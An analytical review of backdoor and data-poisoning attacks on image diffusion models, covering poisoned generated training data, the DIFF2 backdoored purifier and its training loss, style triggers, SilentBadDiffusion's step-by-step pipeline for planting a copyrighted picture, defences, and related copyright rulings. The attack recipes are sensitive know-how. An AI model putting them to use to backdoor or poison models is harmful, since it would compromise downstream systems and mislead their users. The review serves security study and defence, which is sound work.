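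Existing patterns did much worse on generated pictures. COMBAT averaged 22.70% on the original photographs and 7.86% with augmentation. However, these averages include some uninformative cases. On the reduced CIFAR-10, COMBAT reached only 10.77% even without a generator, compared with 97.72% in Lu and colleagues' test on the full dataset. The reduced version has 100 photographs per class, so the attacker had only 20 marked ones. Where a pattern had worked reasonably well on the original photographs, the drop was sometimes clear and sometimes absent. COMBAT fell from 44.77% to 17.31% on faces, while Narcissus went from 73.20% to 75.20% on the same faces.

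Because the stand-in classifier already assigns the marked pictures to the target class, a classifier trained only on clean data might make the same mistake on InvLBA's marked test pictures. The comparison doesn't include that control, so part of the 71.74% may come from marks that fool a clean classifier too, rather than from the poisoned training data. The trigger must also be produced by the same altered generation process, so it can be used in an uploaded file but not on a roadside sign.

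### When generated pictures weakened an attack

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) found contrary evidence in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, which studied an attacker who can poison the data but cannot change the training procedure. They put a visible mark on pictures from various classes, relabelled them as one target class, such as "garbage truck", and trained diffusion models on the poisoned data with the ordinary loss.

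The generators' pictures contained the mark more often than the training pictures with the same label did. With 10% of the training data poisoned, 73.4% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made for "a photo of a garbage truck" contained the mark. In a training set of ten equal classes, about half of the pictures labelled "garbage truck" would be marked, so the amplification is from roughly 50% to 73%, not from 10%.

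The content of the marked pictures depended on the poisoned share. At 10%, most showed something other than a garbage truck, in line with the false labels. Below 5%, most showed a garbage truck with the mark on it, so their labels were correct. This combination never occurred in the training data. The generator had learned from the many correct pictures what a garbage truck looks like and from the few false ones that the mark goes with the words.

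The team then trained one classifier on the poisoned photographs and another on the same number of generated images. The table gives the attack success rate for each classifier on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and Caltech15, which has 15 classes.

| Dataset and mark | 1% poisoned: photographs → generated | 5% poisoned: photographs → generated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, first patch | 87.1% → 0.7% | 99.4% → 55.6% |
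| ImageNette, second patch | 64.6% → 1.4% | 96.3% → 10.4% |
| ImageNette, slight warping | 95.7% → 1.7% | 99.8% → 3.4% |
| Caltech15, first patch | 95.5% → 1.3% | 99.8% → 9.6% |
| Caltech15, second patch | 83.0% → 47.7% | 95.9% → 64.8% |
| Caltech15, slight warping | 90.0% → 29.6% | 99.8% → 52.4% |

Pan and colleagues emphasise that the rate falls below 2% when 1% of the data is poisoned. This holds for every mark on ImageNette but for only one of three on Caltech15. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 to 8 points on ImageNette and by 9 to 13 on Caltech15, so their description of the loss as slight fits only ImageNette.

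Labels explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and Data-Chain, which also produces marked pictures with correct labels. A classifier trained on a marked dog labelled "garbage truck" can predict that label only by using the mark. When the generator replaces the dog with a truck, the mark becomes unnecessary, and the classifier learns little from a plain patch on a correctly labelled picture. Xiang and colleagues tested such patches and measured average success rates of 6% without generated pictures and 7% with them. Data-Chain never relies on false labels, so losing them does not weaken it, and its patterns come from attacks designed to work on correctly labelled pictures.

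The share of marked pictures also matters. When 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes is poisoned, about one in eleven pictures labeled "garbage truck" is marked, while an attacker who follows Data-Chain can mark all of them. Lu and colleagues and Al Nahian's team also designed their fine-tuning attacks to survive the compressor. The poisoner in the 2023 study did not, so the slight warping may have been lost in compression.

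Marks may also work less well when the pictures are easy to recognise. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*'s clean-label setup, the magenta square succeeded 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was right about 83% of the time on ordinary pictures, but only 28.4% of the time on German signs, where it was right 98% of the time. Classifiers trained on ImageNette's generated pictures were also right 91% to 97% of the time, and the marks mostly failed. A classifier that can already recognise an object gains little accuracy from learning a mark. CALISA fits this pattern less well, with an accuracy of 97% and a success rate of 64.4%. None of these teams varied the share, the labels and the type of mark within one experiment, which would settle the question.

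The two sets of results apply to different situations. Users who suspect a few bad labels in their own photographs may get a safer training set by training a generator on those photographs and using the images it produces. They get no such benefit from a generator downloaded from a stranger, because the stranger decided what it learned.

### Small pictures and older generators

These experiments mostly use small images and simple datasets. Nearly all the studies use CIFAR-10, at 32 × 32 pixels, and several of the other datasets have only ten or fifteen classes. The generators are mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 or small models trained for the purpose. Al Nahian and colleagues also applied Eidolon to Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a success rate of 97.37%, and to Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoising network is a transformer. On Stable Diffusion 3, the success rate was 91.30% for one pair of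 classes, birds and cats. Their first attempt on that model made the patch leak into ordinary images, and even the corrected version produced some grainy ones. They also left out the largest of the model's three text encoders.

Nearly all the experiments test classification. The papers mention object detection, medical imaging and industrial inspection as uses for generated data, but an object detector also has to learn where objects are, and a trigger that changes a label may not move or remove a bounding box.

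The amount of real data also varies. Lu's classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 were trained on equal numbers of real and generated images, Al Nahian's on far more generated images than real ones, and Aiken's on generated images alone. If a company added a large collection of its own photographs, a smaller share of the training images would contain the patch. Those photographs would not contradict the link between the patch and a class, though, because ordinary photographs of cats and dogs don't contain the patch.

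### Defences applied to the classifier

Lu and colleagues tested two standard defences on classifiers infected through fine-tuned generators. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean pictures, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary pictures don't. They found no level of pruning that stopped the attack and kept clean accuracy high. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign any picture to that class, and raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change. It raised no alarm here or in Xiang and colleagues' tests on three datasets. Both attacks spread their mark over the whole picture, so the change isn't small in the sense that Neural Cleanse measures. A compact patch like Eidolon's is closer to what Neural Cleanse was designed to find, and these results don't show whether it would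 be detected.

Diffusion models can also be used to defend classifiers. ZIP cleans each incoming picture with a diffusion model before the classifier sees it. Against Eidolon, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.80% to 18.68%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.56% to 52.62%, a loss far larger than the gain from the generated training data. Al Nahian and colleagues ran ZIP with its default settings, and suspect that classifiers trained on few real pictures are unusually sensitive to this cleaning. DataElixir, which cleans the training set instead, lowered InvLBA's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, to between 51% and 82%.

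Amplification can help a defender who has trained a generator on suspect data. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors of poisoned images on both the training images and the generated ones. All three separated marked from unmarked images better in the generated set, with gains ranging from almost zero to about 0.25 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Inspecting the pictures by eye is useless against some of these attacks and quite effective against others. Xiang and colleagues showed 20 people groups of five pictures, one of which was marked, and told them what such marks tend to look like. They picked the wrong picture 80.22% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from guessing. Eidolon's pictures are of dogs and other things labeled "cat". At a trigger probability of 0.02, between 20 and 200 of the 1,000 "cat" pictures would be wrong, depending on how one reads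 the dose table. If 200 were wrong, a person who checked ten at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only 20 were wrong, they would need to check about 100 to have nearly the same chance.

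## Experiments with a backdoored generator inside a running classification system

Some systems filter every incoming image through a diffusion model before classifying it. Nobody collects the filtered images for training, but a backdoor in the diffusion model can immediately cause a wrong classification, even if the classifier learned only from clean data.

### Purification and certification

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small change calculated to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial purification, the defence mentioned earlier, adds a little noise to hide that change and then rebuilds the picture from what the diffusion model has learned about normal images. With the standard noise schedule, the image after 75 of 1,000 steps is 0.97 times the original plus 0.25 times a random number, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. A typical adversarial change of 8 levels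 out of 255 is only 0.06 on that scale, so the noise hides it but leaves the main shapes visible.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure, a purifier of this kind, substantially restores a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. But purification rarely recovers the original picture, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that it mostly smooths or redirects the disturbance. Even a clean purifier therefore changes its input slightly, which makes it harder to recognise a purifier that has been tampered with.

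Robustness certification uses noise to obtain a guarantee. The program makes thousands of copies of an image, adds different noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a large enough lead, no small change to the image can overturn it. The guaranteed radius is

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Most classifiers do badly on noisy images, so a diffusion model cleans each copy first.

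### Training a purifier to spare one pattern

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced DIFF2, an attack on both uses, in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*. The results below come from the paper's final version, *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*.

The attacker first searches for a single pattern r that makes a stand-in classifier mislabel almost any picture. A triggered image x_r is a blend of 95% photograph and 5% pattern. The attacker then fine-tunes a public diffusion model with the loss

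‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + λ · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_r,t, t)‖²

where x_t is the noised version of an ordinary image, x_r,t is the noised version of the same image with the trigger, and λ sets the weight of the second part. Both parts are the normal diffusion loss, and the noising formula stays as it was, unlike in BadDiffusion. The second part teaches the network that the pattern belongs in pictures, so that it rebuilds the pattern instead of removing it.

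A safety component then becomes the way in:

1. A company trains a classifier on clean photographs. It is accurate but, like most classifiers, vulnerable to certain faint patterns, including the attacker's.
2. To remove this weakness, the company downloads the attacker's purifier. It tests the purifier on ordinary and adversarial images, and the results are good.
3. The company sends every incoming image through the purifier.
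4. The attacker submits an image containing the pattern. The purifier adds noise and then rebuilds the image with the pattern still in it.
5. The classifier receives what is still an adversarial image and labels it wrongly.

Without a purifier, the trigger made a ResNet-50 classifier mislabel 82.1% of CIFAR-10 test images. A clean purifier reduced this to 11.6%, about the same as the error rate on ordinary images. With the backdoored purifier, the rate was 81.7%, almost the same as with no purifier. The backdoored purifier lets the trigger through but still stops other patterns.

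### Accuracy with and without the trigger

Li and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a set of 64 × 64 pictures of celebrities that they divided into eight classes by whether the person wore make-up, was smiling and had an open mouth. In each cell, the first figure is for a clean purifier and the second is for the backdoored one.

| Dataset | Ordinary images classified correctly | AutoAttack images classified correctly | Triggered images misclassified | Triggered images given the attacker's class |
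|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 89.0% | 86.1% / 83.9% | 11.6% / 81.7% | 10.4% / 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% / 60.1% | 51.0% / 50.9% | 41.6% / 94.1% | 0.8% / 77.2% |
| CelebA | 75.4% / 75.3% | 40.5% / 39.7% | 37.2% / 70.5% | 18.7% / 62.1% |

The third column counts every error, including images that the classifier would have misclassified anyway. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered images fell from 88.4% to 18.3%, a loss of 70 points. According to the paper's introduction, DIFF2 reduces accuracy after purification by over 80%, which is closer to the error rate than to the loss.

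The attacker does not need to know the victim's classifier, but the attack works better against some designs than others. With a small ResNet-18 as the only stand-in, the CIFAR-10 rates against ResNet-50 were 78.6% for any error and 67.5% for the attacker's class. The higher figures in the table match those the paper gives elsewhere for three stand-ins. Against a vision transformer, whose design is quite different, one stand-in gave 10.4% for the attacker's class, about chance for ten classes. Including a transformer among the stand-ins raised this to 36.5%. On 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures, the rates for the attacker's class ranged from 41.6% against a transformer to 70.2% against ResNet-50.

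The trigger also has to cover the whole picture. When it covered 16 × 16 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, the error rate was about 10%, no higher than the ordinary error rate. An attacker who uploads a file can easily alter every pixel, which isn't possible with only a sticker on a road sign. The team didn't photograph any printed triggers.

Li and colleagues certified the system on 500 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a stated size. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 59.8% to 8.7% for triggered images and from 61.4% to 59.8% for ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 27.4% to 2.4% for triggered images.

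One of the certification results can't be right as described. For triggered CIFAR-10 images, the paper gives a certified accuracy of 17.4% at a radius of 1.0, twice the figure at 0.5. But an image with a guaranteed radius of 1.0 also has one of 0.5, so certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius if the model, images and noise stay the same. The suggested explanation is that larger perturbations disrupt the trigger, but the radius describes the guarantee, not a change made to the image. The drop is too large to dismiss, though its exact size is uncertain.

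The guarantee remains true under the attack because the theorem holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoored model in front of it. A trigger shorter than an image's guaranteed radius therefore cannot change that image's label. DIFF2 works because its trigger can be longer than that radius, reaching a length of about 2.8 at 5% strength over a 32 × 32 colour image. The guarantee also does not ensure that the label is correct, so a triggered image could receive a wrong label with a valid guarantee.

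### Poisoned data and a visible trigger

The attacker may not need to publish a model. In another test, the victim fine-tuned a clean diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with the normal loss, while the attacker slipped triggered images into the training data. When these made up 0.3% of the data (150 images, if the victim used all 50,000 training images), 41.5% of triggered test images were misclassified. The rate rose to 74.9% at 1% and 79.1% at 2%. BadDiffusion cannot work this way because it needs an altered noising formula. DIFF2 only needs the model to treat the trigger pattern as normal, and ordinary training on images with that pattern teaches it to do so.

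Li and colleagues also tried a trigger chosen without regard to the classifier, a 5 × 5 patch in the corner. Here the purifier itself has to turn a harmless picture into an adversarial one. If x̃_r is the adversarial version of the triggered image x_r, the network must learn to report the noise as

ε + √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · (x_r − x̃_r)

so that subtracting the reported noise leaves x̃_r. At step 75, the multiplier is about 4. On CIFAR-10, the system misclassified 87.3% of triggered images and gave 73.8% of them the attacker's class. But accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, and training often collapsed. The clean-purifier figures for this patch are identical to those for the original trigger in all but one cell, so the team may not have measured them separately.

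The patch would be easier to use on a physical object, but the loss of accuracy could reveal the purifier's backdoor. The faint pattern barely affects ordinary accuracy but requires the attacker to control the whole image.

A classifier can also resist the original trigger by itself. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images misclassified 22.2% of triggered images, compared with 19.8% of ordinary ones. The error rate on triggered images rose to 49.5% when the attacker used a stronger trigger prepared against a similarly trained stand-in. The paper describes purification and certification with diffusion models as research uses that companies have not yet deployed, so these results are a warning about a possible design, not about known products.

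### Image repair, editing and feature extraction

Truong and Le (2025) warn in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that a backdoored purifier could compromise an entire system, but they do not test one. Other experiments put a backdoored model in a similar position, but not all of them measure the downstream effects.

In BadDiffusion's inpainting test, described earlier, the model returned a fixed target for damaged pictures that contained the trigger. Chou and colleagues damaged 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures by adding random noise or by removing a line or a box. They scored the quality of the model's outputs but did not pass them to a classifier. The test with added noise resembles purification, but an operator who looked at the outputs would notice the same unrelated picture each time.

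Adapting the early attacks to purification is difficult. Li and colleagues modified TrojDiff in two ways, and the more successful version caused errors on 76.5% of triggered images. However, the system then classified only 23.4% of ordinary images correctly, so most of those errors would probably have occurred without a trigger.

The style of an uploaded picture can also be a trigger. In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Stable Diffusion to return a fixed image when the input resembled Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The training makes the network predict that everything in the noisy picture except the target is noise, so removing the noise leaves the target. The team applied this training only to the less noisy steps. When they applied it to all steps, noise activated the backdoor and the model produced the target whatever the input.

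Gungnir's success rate was 61.5%, lower than that of most attacks that use a patch or a special character. The team counted an attack as successful if the output was similar enough to the target image on LPIPS, and did not measure any downstream task. Unlike a hidden pattern, a popular painting style might well appear in an image that an innocent user uploads. The backdoor also responded to text prompts that asked for the style, so the attacker need not be present. But users would soon complain if the same image appeared whenever someone asked for *Starry Night*.

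Some diffusion models learn features, which are numerical descriptions of a picture that another program can use for classification. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks these features inside the model. Its trigger is a small square of random noise in the lower right corner of the picture. The model divides the picture into patches and reduces each one from 768 numbers to 48. For a picture with the trigger, the attack replaces those numbers with the target image's numbers and trains the model to rebuild the target.

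The paper reports attack success rates of 86.8% to 94.7% on downstream datasets, with accuracy within about 1.5 points of the clean model's. The supplement defines success as structural similarity between the output and the target image, and its description of accuracy could apply to reconstructed images. It is therefore unclear whether the trigger ever caused a classifier to make a wrong decision. The supplement adds that triggered inputs go through the same replacement of numbers when the model is in use. If so, the attacker's code would have to run in the victim's software, and the success rate would not measure a backdoor in the weights alone.

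The evidence for downstream effects is clearer for networks that are not diffusion models. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) put a backdoored denoising network in front of clean classifiers and object detectors that the attacker did not know. When the input image contained the trigger, the network's output contained a pattern that misled the next model, and the detectors reported objects that were not there. *BadSR* (2025) attacks networks that enlarge low-resolution pictures. Its success rates of 81% to 90% measure how often a classifier recognised the attacker's target in the enlarged images. They do not measure wrong decisions in the separate tests of CIFAR-10 classification and object detection.

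### Comparison with training on generated images

A backdoor that spreads through generated training data works only if the victim's own requests produce marked pictures. With DIFF2, the victim only has to install the purifier, and the attacker supplies the trigger with the image to be classified. The attacker needs access to the input in both cases, unless the trigger is something ordinary users supply, such as Gungnir's painting style.

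The timing of the harm also differs. Once installed, a purifier can cause an error each time it processes a triggered image. A generator used for training data affects the classifier during training. Even if the company then deleted the generator and every generated picture, the classifier would still respond to the mark until someone retrained or repaired it.

Replacing the backdoored purifier with a clean one ends the attack. In the CIFAR-10 test, this would reduce errors on triggered images from 81.7% to 11.6%. Removing the purifier without replacing it would not help, because the same trigger pattern fooled the unprotected classifier 82.1% of the time. Removal should be enough for the corner patch, since that trigger depends on the purifier to make the image adversarial. A company that discovers a backdoored purifier may not know which kind of backdoor it has, so it would be safer to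 install a trusted replacement before putting the classifier back into service.

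## Data-poisoning experiments and court cases on copyrighted images

When a generated picture closely copies someone else's work, the person who publishes it and the company behind the generator may face a copyright claim. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether an outsider could cause such copying on purpose. Their attack, SilentBadDiffusion, does not require access to the model or the training program. In their scenario, the attacker owns a picture, plants material that teaches a generator to reproduce it, and then sues the company that trained the generator.

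### How SilentBadDiffusion takes a picture apart

To avoid copying a copyrighted picture, a developer can remove every copy of it from the training data. SilentBadDiffusion gets around this because the data never contains the whole picture. The attacker cuts it into recognisable elements and hides each one in many otherwise unrelated pictures.

One of the paper's lists of elements fits the Pokémon character Bulbasaur. The attack on a picture of it would go as follows:

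1. A language model that can read images lists the main elements in short phrases: red eyes, a smiling face, a blue-green amphibian body and a plant bulb on the back.
2. A segmentation program finds the part of the picture that matches each phrase and cuts it out.
3. For each cut-out, a language model writes a caption for a new picture that includes the phrase. For the bulb, the caption might describe a long-legged yellow creature with a plant bulb on its back.
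4. An inpainting program paints the new picture around the cut-out.
5. A copy detector compares the result with the original. If the two are too similar, the attacker makes another one.

The company collects these pictures along with thousands of ordinary ones and trains the generator as usual. The generator learns the bulb from one group of pictures and the face from another. The attacker then prompts it for a Pokémon with all four features, and it may combine them into the original character. The trigger is the combination of phrases. In the team's tests, ordinary prompts still produced normal pictures, but the team reported no test of prompts with only some of the phrases.

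Every caption matches its picture, so this is clean-label poisoning, and it does not rely on hidden noise that a compressor might remove. The attacker has two conditions to meet:

similarity(generated picture, original) > 0.5

similarity(any poisoned picture, original) < similarity(closest clean picture, original) − 0.02

The similarity measure uses SSCD, a network trained to recognise copied images, including edited ones. SSCD turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of two pictures' lists, which is 1 for identical pictures. In a sample of 400 Pokémon pictures, the clean picture closest to the original scored 0.486 on average and the closest poisoned one 0.443, so by this measure the poisoned pictures resembled the original less than some clean pictures did.

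### Success rates in small and large training sets

Wang, Shen and colleagues tested two situations with Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the first, a company fine-tunes the model on 842 Pokémon pictures, and the target is another Pokémon picture. In the second, the company continues training the model on 3,000 general pictures from LAION, a public list of web images and captions, and the target comes from a collection of images made with the commercial generator Midjourney. The team attacked 20 targets in each situation and generated 100 images per target. The success rate is the share of those images that scored above 0.5 against the original.

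Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, later reran the attack with ten targets per collection.

| Share of training data poisoned | Pokémon, original test | Pokémon, rerun | Midjourney, original test | Midjourney, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.14% | 6.60% | 17.14% | 20.75% |
| 10% | 32.85% | 14.55% | 47.61% | 29.83% |
| 15% | 37.28% | 16.15% | 55.24% | 36.48% |

The attack worked in both laboratories, but at the two higher doses the rerun's success rates were a third to more than a half lower than the original's. The choice of targets probably affects the rates strongly, and ten or twenty targets are too few to give a reliable average.

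These doses are high for an attacker who can only post pictures where a company might collect them. Wang, Shen and colleagues therefore kept the number of poisoned pictures at about 118 and enlarged the clean set. The success rate was 25.17% with 5,000 clean pictures, 15.67% with 10,000, 4.62% with 30,000 and 1.13% with 60,000. The paper's headline claim that a poisoning ratio of 0.2% is enough is based on the 1.13% result.

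A rate of 1.13% would be a poor result for most backdoors, but a copyright owner who wants evidence for a lawsuit needs only one good copy and can generate many images. If every target had the same rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one copy about two-thirds of the time. The average could also come from a few targets that worked well and many that never worked, in which case some owners would never get a copy.

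The team trained for 100 passes through the data, and in the tests in the table the first successful copy appeared after 32 to 61 passes on average. Developers who train large models on hundreds of millions of pictures usually pass over each one only a few times, so the results apply best to hobbyists and companies that fine-tune on a small collection for a long time.

Getting the poisoned pictures into the data is also difficult. Public datasets often list web addresses instead of the images themselves, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put a new picture at the old address. Wang, Shen and colleagues concede that the captions are harder to change, because companies may already have downloaded them. This is a serious obstacle, since each caption has to name the element in its picture. An attacker could instead publish new pages and wait for someone to collect them, but would have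 no control over how many pictures get in. With 10,000 clean pictures, the success rate fell from 15.67% to 6.87% when half of the poisoned pictures got in, and to zero when only six did.

### Why later versions were easier to attack

The paper's title refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion, with 10% of the data poisoned.

| Version | Pokémon | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 18.14% |
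| 1.2 | 13.43% | 32.52% |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 44.62% |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 47.61% |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 45.47% |

Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that the rise occurs because more advanced models memorize each element better and are better at combining several requested things in one picture.

Another of their experiments supports the point about composition. They added pictures that taught the generator to reassemble other, unprotected images from their elements. With four of these pictures, the Midjourney rate rose from 47.61% to 70.24%. With six, the Pokémon rate rose from 32.85% to 66.29%. The generator had evidently already learned many of the elements and needed help combining them. The team did not measure memory separately, so it is unknown how much memory contributed to the effect.

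The five versions have the same basic design, so "stronger" here mainly means further trained, and nearly all the increase comes between versions 1.1 and 1.3. The team attributes the small drop at version 1.5 to an outside evaluation that ranked it slightly below 1.4, but a difference of one or two points over 20 targets is too small to need explaining. Current generators, which neither team attacked, follow long, detailed prompts much more reliably than any of these versions, so they should be easier to attack if the explanation is right.

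### More elements in each poisoned picture

Yang and colleagues tried to make the attack work when only a few poisoned pictures get into the training data. Their first method, ME, puts two elements of the protected picture, instead of one, into each poisoned picture. They were concerned that extra elements would make the poisoned pictures more similar to the original and so easier to detect. Their second method therefore uses a discrete cosine transform to separate an image's gradual changes in brightness from its fine detail. It keeps only the fine detail of each element, which allows three elements per picture.

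They compared the methods on Midjourney targets with 500 clean pictures.

| Poisoned pictures | SilentBadDiffusion | Two elements | Three filtered elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 38.30% | 67.82% | 60.67% |
| 59 | 15.35% | 84.33% | 69.26% |
| 36 | 13.94% | 54.40% | 45.37% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.23% | 12.73% |

The gains with 59 and 36 poisoned pictures are large. With six, the filtered version succeeded about one time in eight, while the two-element version almost always failed. Both new methods did better with 59 poisoned pictures than with 118, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot by chance between runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even six pictures among 500 is more than 1% of the data.

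The similarity scores did not support this concern for the two-element method. The highest similarity between its poisoned pictures and the original averaged 0.408, compared with 0.434 for SilentBadDiffusion. The filtered pictures, with three elements each, scored 0.469. Reducing parts of a picture to fine detail could also make it look odd. Yang and colleagues judged stealth by similarity scores, a plot of image features and example pictures, but did not ask viewers to pick out the poisoned images.

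Many pictures are unsuitable targets. The attack did much worse on collections of emoji, Naruto characters and bird photographs, where the elements were often too large to hide or too small for the generator to reproduce. An owner would have to choose or create a picture that can be divided into elements of a suitable size.

### From a similarity score to infringement

Both teams call their success measure a "copyright infringement rate", but it counts images above a similarity threshold, whereas infringement is a legal conclusion. In the United States, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied the work and took enough of its protected expression to make the two works substantially similar. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts often infer copying from access (a reasonable opportunity to see the work) and similarities that coincidence is unlikely to explain. Someone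 who independently creates a similar picture does not infringe. Under English law, the test is whether the defendant copied the whole work or a substantial part of it. Anyone may use ideas and general styles.

The threshold of 0.5 comes from earlier research on copying by diffusion models, and for Pokémon pictures it is barely above ordinary resemblance. If the clean picture closest to a target scores 0.486 on average, some targets very likely have a clean picture that scores above 0.5. A model that merely imitated that clean picture would then count as a successful attack. Entering the same trigger prompts into a model fine-tuned only on clean pictures would be the obvious control. Wang, Shen and colleagues show example images from such models, and these look different from the originals, but they give no success rate for the models.

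They also tested the threshold on a pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The pair scored 0.47, which they take as evidence that 0.5 is a reasonable threshold. But 0.47 is below the threshold, so by their own rule the pair is not infringing. A legal complaint is also only an allegation, so the pair's score is not evidence for or against the threshold.

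A similarity score for the whole image can also miss what matters in law. Each poisoned picture contains an exact cut-out from the protected work. The paper treats these pictures as lawful because they score below 0.5, but a court could decide that a distinctive face or figure is by itself a substantial part of the work. Two pictures could also score highly because they share a plain background and a common pose, neither of which anyone owns.

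In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found similar problems with two simpler measures, pixel distance and LPIPS. In their examples, the image that more clearly showed Spider-Man was further from real Spider-Man pictures by both measures. They instead had five people judge whether each image resembled the character. That is closer to the question a court would ask, but it doesn't address copying, permission or any defence.

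Their main experiment also shows that generators can draw famous characters without a backdoor. They gave unmodified generators descriptions that did not include the character's name. SDXL drew a recognisable character for 93.8% of the Superman prompts, 76.6% of the Spider-Man prompts and 9.6% of the Super Mario prompts. These prompts are much like SilentBadDiffusion's trigger, so a description that produces a famous character is not evidence of poisoning. Planting pictures in the training data makes a difference mainly for obscure works that a generator could not otherwise reproduce.

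The Midjourney images stood in for protected works, but US law does not protect images that a machine made without human authorship. Many of the copies counted as "infringements" may therefore not have infringed anyone's rights, although the technical result would presumably be the same for a human artist's painting.

### Rulings on the maker, the host and the user

The court cases described here all concern works that companies had collected themselves. None involved an owner who had deliberately planted training data, so they give only indirect guidance on a poisoned model.

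In November 2025, the High Court of Justice decided Getty's English case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). After Stability blocked the prompts in question, Getty had dropped its claim that generated pictures copied its photographs, so the court did not rule on it. Getty also dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, while accepting that the model did not store them.

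In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the judge rejected the argument that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, she held that an infringing copy has to reproduce the work and that the weights contained only learned patterns. Her conclusion, as quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, covers a model that "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works". A poisoned generator that returns a protected picture on request would not clearly fit that description. Experts for both sides agreed at the trial that a model can reproduce training images, most likely when the data contain many duplicates. The ruling may be overturned, since Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's challenge in November 2026.

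A German court has been less favourable to developers. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its language models had memorised. The Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible a week after the Getty judgment, as Managing IP notes in *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*. The court treated memorised lyrics as copies inside the model, which is close to the argument that a copyright owner could make about a poisoned image generator.

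In July 2026 the same court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates music. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de, reports that Suno may not copy certain songs or train on them without permission. Suno had admitted using one of the six disputed songs, "Forever Young", during development. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages, while *KI-Urteil* reports that this has not been finally decided. Both accounts could be right if the court ruled that Suno owes damages but did not set the amount. The Suno ruling is not final, and the OpenAI ruling is under appeal.

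Google may have to answer for news articles that its Gemini chatbot reproduces, in the view of an adviser to the EU's top court, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court does not have to follow the opinion.

In the main recent US appeal decision, a federal court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Ross's product was not an image generator, so the decision has little bearing on pictures that reappear in a model's output. Other claims are at an earlier stage. Evox, a car photography company, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, Law360 reports in *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

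On this evidence, the company that trains a generator faces the most legal risk. In the trade mark part of the English case, Getty complained that some images carried its watermarks, and Stability argued that its users were responsible. The judge rejected that argument because Stability had chosen the training data, according to Osborne Clarke's *Getty v Stability AI*. Brand logos that an attacker plants through poisoned data, as in *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), could raise the same issue. The judge's reasoning applies less clearly to a poisoned model, because the company chose the data without knowing they were poisoned.

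A model hub is at more legal risk if a court regards a model's weights as a copy. Paul Weiss notes in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the English judge counted offering weights for download in the United Kingdom as importing them. An importer is liable only if it knew, or had reason to believe, that what it imported was an infringing copy. A hub hosting a poisoned model would usually not know this until someone complained. Its defence would be much weaker if it kept the file online after a credible complaint.

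Not knowing that a picture was copied is generally no defence to infringement for users who publish it in the United States or the United Kingdom, though it can reduce what they owe. According to Managing IP, the English judgment leaves room to hold users responsible if they deliberately seek infringing images. Users are unlikely to trigger SilentBadDiffusion by accident, however, because they would have to name all or most of the picture's elements.

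### An owner who plants the material and then sues

The SilentBadDiffusion experiments show that planted pictures can make a generator produce a close likeness. They do not establish whether the imagined plaintiff would win in court, which has to be inferred from general principles.

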